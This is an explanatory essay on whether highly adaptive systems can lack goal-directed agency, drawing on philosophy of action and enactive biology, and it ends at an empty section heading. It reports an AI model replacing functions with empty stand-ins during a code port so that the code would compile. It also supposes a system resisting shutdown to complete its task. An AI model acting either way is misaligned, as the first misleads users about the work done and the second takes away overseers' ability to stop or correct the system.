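# Whether highly adaptive systems can be built without goal-directed agency

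## What the question asks

An adaptive system changes what it does as its circumstances change. Living organisms do this, and so do simple control devices and many AI systems. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about which of these systems are agents, meaning, roughly, things that act to achieve goals and do more than react. The disagreement now matters in practice because companies sell AI products as "agents" and some engineers hope to build systems that cope well with new conditions but have no goals of their own.

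The question is confusing partly because software engineers and philosophers use similar words differently. In software engineering, "agentic" is a technical term for programs that pursue goals, use tools and run with some independence. In philosophy, as *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out, "agency" means the exercise of a capacity to act, and it raises questions about intentions and mental causes. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, describes how public and sometimes scientific discussion shifts from one sense to the other.

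### Three examples

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. It keeps the temperature steady even on cold nights or when windows are open. Whoever sets the dial decides what counts as success. If the room stays cold, the people in it suffer, but the thermostat is unaffected.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards higher concentrations of sugar and other attractants. Most bacteria are too small to sense a difference in concentration along their bodies, so they respond to changes over time, using what *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* describes as a rudimentary form of memory. When the cell's flagella, the filaments that propel it, turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell tumbles into a roughly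 random new direction. Without a gradient, a run lasts about one second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*. A signalling system inside the cell compares the present concentration with the recent past. If the concentration is rising, the cell keeps running; otherwise it tumbles and sets off again. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* notes that this strategy works whether the local concentration is very low or very high.

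The bacterium reaches better feeding grounds without ever choosing a direction. No designer or user set the standard for what counts as better. Some authors trace this standard to the cell's own need to keep its chemistry running, others to natural selection. Failure affects the bacterium itself, because it will cease to exist if it goes long enough without food.

The remaining example is a long programming job. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who works at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that the work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the peak. Sumner guesses that three engineers would have needed about a year. Software around the model organised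 the work into loops in which one copy of Claude wrote or repaired a piece of code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At one point the compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, produced about 16,000 errors for the new code, and the loops worked through them as a queue. The loops then turned to failing tests, and two days after the first run of the full automated checks, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

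Success here meant passing Bun's existing test suite, and Sumner decided when to merge the result. If the port had failed, Sumner would have lost some days and a lot of money, but the model would not have changed. The loops did fail at one point, when Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile and Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which defeated the purpose of the request. Sumner told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround, and the stand-ins stopped within hours.

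### Terms

Competence is the ability to reach good results across varied and changing conditions, whoever set the standard of success. Behaviour is goal-directed if it keeps adjusting to reach an outcome when conditions change or obstacles arise. Either can occur without the other. A weak chess player tries to win but loses, while a pocket calculator gets every sum right without pursuing any outcome.

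Agency is the capacity to act for ends, though accounts differ over what else it requires. Where the ends come from matters a great deal. A system's own ends are goals or norms that arise from its own organisation rather than from a designer or user. An assigned goal comes from outside, through training, programming or an instruction. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with another goal. For example, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door that blocked its way across a grid. We need not assume that the model had any other use for the key. Staying in operation can be an instrumental goal in the same way, because a system that has been switched off cannot finish its task.

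A language model is a mathematical function, typically with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and other software uses those probabilities to produce text. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to collect more of it. The designers choose what earns the reward.

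A policy is the rule a system uses to turn its observations, and any goal it has received, into actions. For their grid, Arghal and colleagues write it as π(*a* | *s*), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The thermostat's policy fits on one line. The bacterium's is hardly longer and does not include the sugar's location.

A scaffold is the ordinary software around a language model that gives it memory, tools, schedules and instructions. A language-model agent is a language model given a scaffold and a task and run in a loop, so that it takes many steps without a person prompting each one. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) identifies the agent with the organised loop rather than with any of its components. The Bun port fits this view fairly well, because much of the persistence over 11 days came from loops that kept feeding errors back to the model, and Sumner changed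 how the whole system behaved by editing the loops.

Most definitions of agency in computer science leave out where goals come from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. The Bun system meets most of this definition, though Sumner watched it much of the time. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) is more careful than most. It includes generating one's own goals in autonomy, and treats autonomy as one of several components of agency.

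### Three readings of the question

The question whether highly adaptive systems can do without goal-directed agency runs at least three questions together.

One question is whether a system can be competent without steering towards outcomes. The calculator shows that it can when the task is narrow and nothing gets in the way. It is much less clear whether the same holds for a job like the Bun port, where nobody could list the obstacles in advance.

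Another question is whether a system can steer towards outcomes without having ends of its own. A thermostat seems to, since it steers a room's temperature towards a number that somebody else picked. Many philosophers extend the point to present AI. At the symposium that Facal reports, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that AI agents interact and adapt but that their goals remain externally assigned, and Xabier Barandiaran proposed calling current AI intelligence without agency. Jeff Sebo cautioned that biology and upbringing shape human goals too, so an outside origin cannot by itself disqualify a goal as one's own. Anyone who denies that AI systems have their own ends therefore has to say which kind of outside influence disqualifies a goal.

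The third question is whether either property, steering or having one's own ends, appears unplanned when developers make systems more competent. Anandi Hattiangadi, also at the symposium, questioned the common assumption that greater intelligence brings agency. The answer depends on what training and use do to actual systems, so a philosophical definition cannot settle it.

Someone can consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. They might think that difficult tasks always require steering but that steering never requires ends of one's own. On that view, the Bun port needed a system that kept pushing towards passing tests, and Sumner supplied every target. Someone else might think that competent systems that steer towards nothing are possible, but still expect developers to end up with systems that steer, because training that rewards finished tasks favours whatever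 finishes them. Competence without steering would then be possible, but a developer would have to keep working to preserve it. A third person might expect systems to develop unplanned instrumental goals but never ends of their own. Such a system might resist shutdown in order to complete an assigned task, and from outside it might look a good deal like an organism trying to stay alive.

The thermostat example proves less than people sometimes think. It shows that a very simple device can steer without having goals of its own, but it doesn't show whether a more competent system could do the same.

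### The standard view of agency as intentional action

Most philosophers of action begin with intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the modern form of this view to Elizabeth Anscombe's and Donald Davidson's work from the 1950s and 1960s. On the standard conception, a being has agency if and only if it can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Suppose you turn on a light and unintentionally alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar still counts as something you did, because you meant to turn on the light, and alerting the burglar was either the same event or followed from it.

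The standard theory adds that an action is intentional when the right mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire causes the movement, but he does not let go intentionally.

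These mental states are usually understood as representations, with contents such as *there is sugar over there*, and it would be a stretch to credit *E. coli* with any. One could conclude that the bacterium is not an agent, and James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, comes close to that view. He says the word gets its meaning from the way people talk about one another's intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and it is unclear how to extend it to cases where those concepts don't apply. But the standard theory does not settle the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can be read as an account of one central kind of agency, the intentional kind, which leaves room for more basic kinds. It is then compatible with the "minimal agency" that Barandiaran and two colleagues ascribed to bacteria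 in 2009, on the grounds that bacteria make their own boundary, generate their own norms and are the source of their interactions. Pacherie (2026) says in *Agency* that, more generally, taking human intentional action as the starting point makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

For AI, the standard view gives an answer only when combined with a view about mental states. Daniel Dennett held that attributing beliefs and desires is appropriate whenever it helps to predict behaviour, and on that basis an AI system can count as an intentional agent. Realists require the system to have the right internal states, and it is far from obvious that any AI system has them. The Bun port shows how easily people adopt Dennett's approach. Sumner writes that the Claude that wrote the code "wants" it accepted and the Claude that reviews it "wants" to find issues. Sumner split the work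 between them accordingly, and the description helped. But both are copies of the same model given different instructions and text, and a realist would ask what in either copy corresponds to the wanting.

### What depends on the label

The risk from an AI system depends less on whether its ends are its own than the philosophical debate might suggest. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which says control is lost when general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A system could meet that definition while pursuing a goal that its user typed in. The risk depends on whether the system keeps pursuing its goal when people try to stop or redirect it, and on whether it acquires instrumental goals that nobody planned, and a proof that AI systems lack ends of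 their own would give little reassurance about either.

Calling an AI system an "agent" can obscure who is responsible for what it does. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems carry out purposes set from outside, and that describing them as independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy them. In 2022, for example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline later argued in a legal dispute that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to rule out such defences, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), cites the case but notes that no defendant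 had yet succeeded with one.

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025). The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The statute's definition of AI allows for varying autonomy and for "explicit or implicit objectives", so California can accept that a system has objectives of some sort and still reject this defense. That seems a sounder basis for the rule than the claim that every AI purpose comes from outside, because it would still hold if a system turned out to have goals that no developer intended.

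If competence does not need steering, designers can try to build capable tools that answer questions without pursuing goals, an idea long debated under the name "tool AI". If it does, they have to decide where to put the steering. An engineer can read and edit a scaffold, as Sumner did repeatedly, but goals that training has left inside a model are much harder to find. Failure handling, upgrades and audits are also among the things that become more difficult when a system persists and accumulates experience, according to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026).

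### Kinds of evidence

Conceptual accounts from the philosophy of biology can settle what would count as a system's own ends, and whether a proposed criterion includes thermostats or excludes bacteria, but they can't be used to predict what a training run will produce. Mathematical results can show that any system that performs well enough, under stated assumptions, must have certain internal information or structure. How far these results apply depends on how closely real systems meet the assumptions, and a theorem about performance is unlikely to settle whose goal a system serves. An engineering design could prove that highly competent systems without goals are possible if it produced even one that did not steer towards anything. It would take longer to find out whether the design stays that way as people extend it.

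Experiments with cells and simulated organisms let researchers remove or alter one mechanism at a time. For instance, they can test whether a bacterium still swims towards a chemical that doesn't benefit it, which is evidence about whether its swimming depends on its needs or is a fixed response to the chemical.

Researchers can inspect the inside of trained AI systems in a way they can with few organisms, which is useful because behaviour can mislead. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system may pursue a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and that a system with unwanted goals may behave well when that serves them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either behaviour or internal measurements can objectively settle whether a system is goal-directed. They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better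 than any other, so a measure based on the best route cannot distinguish searching for cheese from wandering at random. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits the system. Even if that conclusion goes too far, an experiment can show that a system steers toward a goal without showing whose goal it is.

Observing AI agents in use can show that some unplanned behaviour happens with real tools and real people, which no laboratory task quite guarantees. Observation is less useful for identifying causes, because behaviour nobody asked for may come from the model, the scaffold or a badly worded instruction, and investigators often have to work out which from logs afterwards.

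## Agency as self-production and self-maintenance

One tradition in the philosophy of biology holds, roughly, that a living thing has ends of its own because it continuously makes itself and would fall apart if it stopped. It tries to explain how a bacterium that runs out of sugar has failed at something, even though nobody gave it the task, without appealing to a mind, a designer or natural selection. If the account is right, there is a principled difference between a bacterium and a thermostat that doesn't depend on how clever either is. The account took several decades to develop, and the two biologists who started it rejected the conclusion that most of their successors draw from it.

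### Autopoiesis

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that all living things share autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components. The components' interactions continually regenerate the network, and the components form a boundary that makes it a distinct unit in space.

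The standard example is the cell. Its metabolism makes the fatty molecules that form the membrane, and the membrane keeps the cell's chemicals concentrated enough to react quickly and make more membrane, so neither lasts without the other. The cell replaces most of its molecules over time, but the way its parts depend on one another stays the same. Maturana and Varela call this pattern of relations the cell's organisation. They call the particular parts that realise it at a given moment, and the relations between them, the cell's structure.

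Like an autopoietic system, a car contains many processes that depend on one another, but it doesn't make its own pistons. A crystal's identity depends on the positions of its atoms, which need no upkeep once they are in place. A thermostat is a closer comparison, since it holds a room's temperature steady as an autopoietic system holds its own organisation steady.

Maturana and Varela held that any physical system with this organisation is alive. The definition does not mention carbon, DNA or reproduction, and they saw no reason why humans could not build such a system. *Autopoiesis*, a 1974 paper by Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, had already presented a computer model of a minimal case.

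### Why Maturana and Varela rejected purpose

Maturana and Varela spend much of a chapter arguing against the idea that a cell's purpose is to keep itself going. Biologists of the time, including Jacques Monod, often described organisms as embodying a project or program. Maturana and Varela thought this confused a system with someone's description of it.

Maturana and Varela hold that the organisation of any machine, living or not, consists of relations between its parts and rules for how those parts change. Given the right conditions, each state follows from the one before. An observer who considers an earlier and a later state together can say that the earlier one occurred for the sake of the later one. This is often a convenient way to explain a machine to somebody else, but it does not identify any process that helps to produce the later state. Maturana and Varela conclude that living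 things are "purposeless systems".

This argument applies to every system that follows a predictable course, and Maturana and Varela include themselves, as writers of their book, among the organisms that appear to set purposes in advance. If they did intend to write it, the argument has a flaw. The flaw is most likely the assumption that a purpose would have to be an extra process alongside the physical ones, when it could be a pattern in how the physical processes respond to change. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) takes a test for such a pattern from the philosopher Denis Walsh, in which one holds the goal fixed, varies the circumstances, and checks whether the means change to suit them. For example, if the sugar in a dish is moved to the other side, the bacteria end up there too.

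A thermostat also passes Walsh's test, because it heats for longer on a colder night. Passing the test therefore shows that a system adjusts its behavior toward a goal, but not whether the goal is the system's own. To account for a system's own goals, theorists in this tradition had to add something to autopoiesis.

### Adaptivity

Varela later changed his mind about purpose, and in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber he argued that living things are purposive by nature. Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, objected that autopoiesis alone cannot support this conclusion, because it is all or nothing. A system is autopoietic as long as its network keeps regenerating itself, and it ceases to exist when the network fails. The definition doesn't distinguish between doing better and doing worse, so a cell close to starving has the same status as a well-fed one.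 It also gives no reason why a cell would act before it broke down, since a system could be autopoietic merely because nothing had yet disturbed it enough to destroy it.

Di Paolo's remedy is adaptivity, a system's regulation of itself according to whether it is moving towards or away from breakdown. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls below some level, and let the margin *d* be the amount by which the store exceeds that level. Autopoiesis requires only that *d* stay above zero. Adaptivity requires that when *d* is small, the cell respond differently depending on whether *d* is shrinking or growing, and that it slow or reverse any decline before *d* reaches zero. A real cell has many such margins.

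This gives actions a beginning and an end. On Di Paolo's description, an action starts when the system senses a negative tendency and switches on a corrective mechanism. It ends when the tendency reverses and the mechanism switches off. *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being* (Huffermann, 2025) uses a burning candle to illustrate a system without this ability. A candle covered with a glass uses up the oxygen and goes out. If it started trying to get out from under the glass, we would be justified in calling it alive.

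### Precariousness and norms

A laptop that dims its screen when the battery runs low has something like adaptivity, since it detects that its charge is falling and acts to slow the decline. Few people would say the laptop has a stake in whether the battery runs out. Its manufacturer chose the threshold, and if the battery goes flat, the laptop is undamaged and works again once somebody plugs it in.

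A cell is precarious, meaning that it will decay unless its own activity keeps renewing it. Some organisms survive for long periods in a dormant state, though even then their parts slowly decay. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose work on metabolism in the 1960s influenced much of this literature, argued that a rock continues to exist through inertia, whereas an organism has to keep doing something to exist. Huffermann summarises the position of the enactive approach, the school that grew out of Varela's later work, in two equations: life is autonomy plus adaptivity, and autonomy is operational closure plus precariousness. Operational closure means that every process in the system depends on other processes in the system. The system can also depend on outside processes that don't depend on it, as a plant depends on sunlight.

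Norms are supposed to follow from this. Unlike a planet, which can't disobey the law of gravity, a cell can fail to do what its own continuation requires. The cell's organisation therefore makes some conditions better for it than others, without anyone having to judge them. Huffermann adds that the enactive approach doesn't require an ideal state that every organism strives towards, since many conditions are equally good for a given organism and the standard can shift over its lifetime. By the same reasoning, sugar is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. Enactive writers call an organism's differing responses to what is good or bad for it "sense-making".

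### Closure of constraints

Hurricanes and candle flames are difficult cases for the view that self-maintenance is enough for agency, because both are precarious and sustain themselves, yet neither seems to have goals. In a hurricane, warm, moist air rises and its vapour condenses, releasing heat that drives more air upwards. The low pressure underneath draws in more moist air, and the storm continues until it moves over land or cold water. Similarly, the heat of a candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that it burns.

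Adaptivity rules them out, because neither acts to save itself. But the philosophers of biology Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who set out their view in a 2015 book, think there is already a difference in how such systems are put together. They start from the idea of a constraint, something that channels a process without being used up in it. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged, though it eventually breaks down and the cell has to make another. Closure of constraints means that each constraint depends on processes that other constraints in the system channel, so that they keep one another in existence. The closure concerns only this mutual dependence, and matter and energy flow through the system all the time.

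Barandiaran gives a toy example, a protocell with three metabolites, A, B and C, and three reactions:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

Here F is food, W is waste, and M is a molecule that assembles into a membrane around the rest. In total, one turn of the cycle converts one molecule of food into an extra A, one molecule of waste and one of membrane. The membrane controls how fast food comes in. If food enters too quickly, the protocell bursts, and if it enters too slowly, the cycle runs down. B has to yield M quickly enough to replace the membrane molecules that decay. Each part therefore has to work within a range of rates set by what the other parts require. This is a fairly concrete version of the claim that norms come from a system's own organisation. It also gives a sense of "function" that does not mention a designer, in which the function of M is its contribution to maintaining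 the whole system, including M itself.

Barandiaran contrasts the protocell with tornadoes and with convection cells, the regular rolling patterns that appear in a shallow layer of liquid heated from below. In these cases every molecule contributes to the pattern in much the same way. There is in effect one part, the overall pattern, and one function, keeping the pattern going. No component makes or repairs another. He concedes the distinction is not sharp. Some large thunderstorms have distinct regions that each help sustain the storm, although these storms are short-lived and adapt very little.

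*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) emphasises that timing matters here too. An enzyme may act in a thousandth of a second, last for hours, and take minutes to replace. A diagram of dependencies can show closure, but a physical system achieves it only if it replaces its parts as fast as they decay.

Closure of constraints is not enough for agency, since an ecosystem might have it without acting on anything. Moreno and Mossio reserve the word "agency" for the part of a closed organisation that deals with the outside world.

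### The three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde made the most influential attempt to turn all this into a definition in *Defining Agency* (2009). They object that most definitions in robotics and AI rely on words like "sensing", "goal" and "action" that need as much explanation as "agent" does. They start instead from a description they expect nobody to dispute, in which an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They then ask what each part requires.

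**Individuality.** The system has to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, lamp and computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. They argue that if every individual depended on an observer in this way, the observer would need another observer to count as an individual, and so on without end. So some things must individuate themselves. The bacterium does so by producing and repairing its own parts, including its membrane.

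**Interactional asymmetry** requires the system to be the source of the interaction. Being the source is difficult to define. A gliding bird is acting even though the wind does nearly all the work, so an agent need not supply the energy for what it does. Statistical measures of influence do not help much either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, and gravity dominates both descents.

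Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker requirement than causation. They describe the interaction with two equations, d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*), where *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. These two equations treat the system and the environment symmetrically. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), which applies only for some time interval *T*. During that interval, the system's own state changes *p*, a subset of the conditions in *Q*. The diver's muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then produces the fall. For the bacterium, *p* would include how often its flagella reverse direction. By changing this, the bacterium can alter how its encounters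 with sugar unfold, even though it can't push the sugar around.

They admit this part of the account is incomplete. The environment can change the conditions too, and in their definition they state only that it typically doesn't do so in the same systematic way.

**Normativity** requires the system to regulate its interaction with its environment according to a norm that it generates. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they aren't actions, because they neither succeed nor fail at anything. A bacterium's swimming can succeed or fail, because the cell needs what it is swimming towards.

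They apply the three conditions to five cases. Individuality is a precondition for the other two, so the gas, which is not an individual, meets none. The osmotic cell, the person with tremors and the kitten are all individuals, but each fails to meet at least one of the other two conditions.

| Case | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
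| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the exchange benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinsonian tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium's entry is specifically about a bacterium whose metabolism regulates its swimming. If a fixed pathway instead sent a cell towards a certain chemical whether or not the chemical did it any good, swimming would still usually help the cell survive, but it would be much less closely linked to the cell's needs. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues go further and say that a subsystem enforcing a fixed norm, regardless of the rest of the agent's state, acts as an external constraint on the agent. Taken strictly, this means that a bacterium could fully satisfy the individuality condition and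 still not be an agent when it swims. Experiments are needed to determine how far real bacteria fit the entry.

From these conditions they derive a definition meant to describe the kind of organisation that would satisfy them. A system *S* is an agent for a particular coupling with an environment *E* if and only if:

1. *S* is a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down in isolation.
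2. *E* consists of the processes outside the network that affect it and that it affects.
3. *S* depends on certain conditions, which its own organisation specifies and which depend in turn on *E*.
4. *S* alters the constraints on its coupling with *E*, and the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up *S*.

The definition makes a system an agent only "for a particular coupling," so no system is an agent in all its interactions. A cell can be an agent when it swims but not when water seeps through its membrane. The definition also doesn't require a system to represent a goal. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, *E. coli* has no access to the fact that it is moving through space. It senses a series of rises and falls in concentration, which vary with what its flagella are doing.

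Critics dispute whether defining agency as self-production and self-maintenance makes it independent of an observer's choices, since someone has to decide what counts as a process and what counts as a condition.

### The simplest possible agent

Moreno's *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018) distinguishes two questions about how little a system needs to be an agent. The first is which known agent is the simplest. The second is what the simplest possible agent would be, whether made in a laboratory or arising in some hypothetical origin of life. Moreno considers the second question more radical because it concerns the simplest materials and organisation that would produce agency at all, and the simplest surviving organisms may contain a lot that agency does not need.

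One candidate is a cell that pumps ions. Water tends to flow into a cell when its contents are more concentrated than the surroundings, and enough of it will burst the membrane. A cell can control this pressure by using energy to move ions across its membrane against their natural direction of flow. Barandiaran and colleagues cite earlier work by Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo that treats such pumping as one of the simplest examples of a system regulating its exchange with the environment to maintain itself. The cell itself doesn't have to move. The cell in the table that undergoes passive osmosis could have the same membrane and water, but only the pumping cell controls the exchange through its own organisation.

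This example also shows how little acting differs from merely living at this scale. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue that in basic natural systems, building oneself and acting on the environment are two aspects of one organisation, and that we separate them only in thought. The pump is both a product of metabolism and a means of dealing with the outside world. The two aspects start to separate later in evolution, a trend that Moreno and Etxeberria connect with increasing size.

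Moreno argues that we need to study how biology produced agents, both to make sense of paradoxical minimal cases and to learn how to build artificial ones. The current state of laboratory synthesis gives this some support. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, despite detailed knowledge of the molecules involved, and they think we still need to understand how the parts work together over time. On the other hand, synthesis isn't limited to what evolution left behind, and if the simplest possible agent is much simpler than any cell, studying cells could mislead people about what is essential.

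### From needing something to having it as an end

The biological account relies on an inference that is easy to make without noticing: a bacterium needs sugar to persist, so sugar is good for it, so getting sugar is one of its ends.

Something can be good for a system without being one of its ends. Warmth is good for a kitten, but the kitten isn't acting when its mother warms it. Sailors needed vitamin C for centuries before anybody looked for it. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept such cases, since they require the system itself to regulate the interaction. Something is an end only if its being good for the system helps explain what the system does. Adaptivity is meant to supply that explanation. If a cell changes course because its energy is running low, its need for energy helps explain why it moves.

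It is much harder to defend the step from "the system needs this to persist" to "this is good for the system". A snowman needs cold weather to persist, but nobody thinks a thaw is bad for the snowman. Everything that can be destroyed has conditions for persisting, and it is unclear why these should become goals in some cases and not in others. López-Díaz and Gershenson raise a version of this objection against several theories, including that of Barandiaran and colleagues. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If an observer may ascribe agency to any system that tends to maintain some state, the term no longer distinguishes norms that a system generates from functions that a user imposes on it.

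Defenders can reply that they never inferred goals from persistence conditions alone. Only the cell regulates the conditions on which its existence depends and exists because it keeps doing so. The snowman does nothing to stay cold. The hurricane keeps itself going, but it does nothing different when its supply of warm water starts to fail. The thermostat changes its behaviour, but it regulates the temperature of a room and would last just as long if it didn't.

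This deals with the snowman and the thermostat. The flame is a harder case, at least under the literal wording of the 2009 definition. Burning releases heat, heat vaporises wax, and vapour feeds the burning. Hot air rises and draws in fresh oxygen. Each of these processes depends on another and enables another, and none would last long by itself. The rising air also changes the flame's exchange with its surroundings in a way that helps keep it burning. A defender could say, as Barandiaran does of tornadoes, that this is one pattern and not a network of distinct parts, but that seems to depend on how finely one describes it. A safer definition would require adaptivity in Di Paolo's full sense, with a response that differs according to whether the system is approaching breakdown, which a candle under a glass does not have.

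If a system regulates the conditions of its own survival, it steers towards survival and will cease to exist if it fails. It doesn't follow that survival is good for it. Jonas held that to exist is the intrinsic goal of metabolism, but this restates the conclusion more than it supports it. A defender's best option is probably to use "good" in a weaker sense, in which the system's own organisation determines what counts as success, without implying that anything matters to the system in the way that pain matters to a person. The inference then holds, and the bacterium has ends of its own in the sense relevant to this debate. Showing that it has interests deserving moral concern would require a further argument.

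Some writers sympathetic to the organisational approach do not think that closure alone gives a system goals. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, treats closure and an embodied goal as separate requirements for autonomous agency, and holds that so far only organisms meet both. On this view, biologists have to show how something in the organism, such as cell signalling or a nervous system, embodies the goal, and can't infer it just from the fact that the organism maintains itself.

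A different kind of difficulty is that much purposeful behaviour doesn't help the animal survive. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upstream to spawn and then die. A theory that traces biological ends to natural selection can easily explain this, but one that traces them to self-maintenance has trouble with it. Defenders of the self-maintenance theory can either accept that some purposes have nothing to do with the organism's own continuation, or argue that such behaviour helps maintain a larger self-sustaining system, such as a lineage of organisms. The first option makes the theory less unified, and the second risks stretching "self-maintenance" so far that no behaviour could count against the theory.

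López-Díaz and Gershenson respond to these problems by distinguishing capacities that earlier writers conflated. On their account, a system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints while matter flows through it. It is goal-directed if its activity favours the conditions for its own viability. It is an agent only if it also has an internal anticipatory structure, so that it adjusts how it interacts with its environment in light of possible futures. A system is open-ended if it can rebuild the variables and norms that define its future viability. They derive these distinctions from a formal model of the cell as a system that fabricates and assembles its own parts, deleting relations from the model to see which capacities remain. They do not present these capacities as successive stages of evolution.

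Requiring anticipation makes the criterion for agency stricter. It clearly excludes the flame, and presumably also a protocell that only repairs its membrane. The bacterium is a less clear case. Its response could be called a very crude form of anticipation, since a rising concentration predicts more sugar ahead, or a reaction to a difference that has already happened. Di Paolo's adaptivity can be read in the same two ways, since responding to a tendency means responding to where things are heading.

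### Habits and agents that are not alive

Maturana and Varela's definition was about living things, and much of the later work also starts with metabolism. But the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues doesn't require the interdependent processes to be chemical. They suggest that the processes could be patterns of brain activity, loops of perception and movement, or social habits. On this view, a living system is an agent if it has to regulate its interactions to keep going, but an agent need not be alive. Some others in the same tradition, including Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo, tie autonomy more closely to biological organisation.

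A habit, in this sense, is a pattern of behaviour that helps create the conditions for its own repetition. Consider someone who runs every morning. Running keeps her fit enough to run, and on days off she feels restless, which prompts her to run the next day. If she stops for several months, both the fitness and the restlessness fade. The habit is therefore precarious, and running renews it. It may also belong to a network of habits that support each other, as when going to bed early makes it easier to run and running makes her tired enough to go to bed early. If a sore knee threatens the habit, she may shorten her route to preserve it. Each of these features has a counterpart in the cell.

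Smoking shows why such a pattern might have a norm distinct from the body's. Each cigarette helps sustain the craving that leads to the next one, but it also damages the smoker's lungs. If norms come from what a self-sustaining organisation needs to continue, a single person can contain conflicting norms. Barandiaran and colleagues expect something like this, as they describe most natural agents as involving several scales of autonomy, among them metabolic, immune, neural and social ones, that regulate one another.

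The extension explains how people and other animals can pursue ends that do nothing for their metabolism, as they often do, and it answers at least part of the objection about behaviour that doesn't promote survival. Huffermann also concludes that a cognitive agent need not be a biological individual. We first learn what self-maintenance and its norms look like from living things, but other self-organising systems could in principle have them too.

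It also makes the step from persistence to goodness seem harder to defend. Few people would say that quitting smoking is bad for the habit, though it is good for the smoker. If they are right, a precarious, self-sustaining organisation does not by itself generate a good, and a critic will ask why metabolism should be different. If quitting is in fact bad for the habit, there may be agents or near-agents in many places where nobody expected them. The management theorist Stafford Beer accepted something like this second view in a preface to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, where he argued that firms, universities and whole countries are autopoietic and therefore alive. Maturana and Varela were unwilling to go that far.

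Perhaps the most defensible position is that habits count only when they form a network that regulates itself as a whole, just as chemical reactions count only when they form a metabolism. An isolated craving would then have no ends, but a person's habits as a whole might. This position allows for an agent without a metabolism, though such an agent would not be easy to build. Storing routines would not be enough, because a stored routine persists unchanged whether or not it is used. The routines would have to decay without exercise and depend on one another for renewal, and the system would have to detect when they were failing and respond.

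## Accounts of agency that do not require self-production

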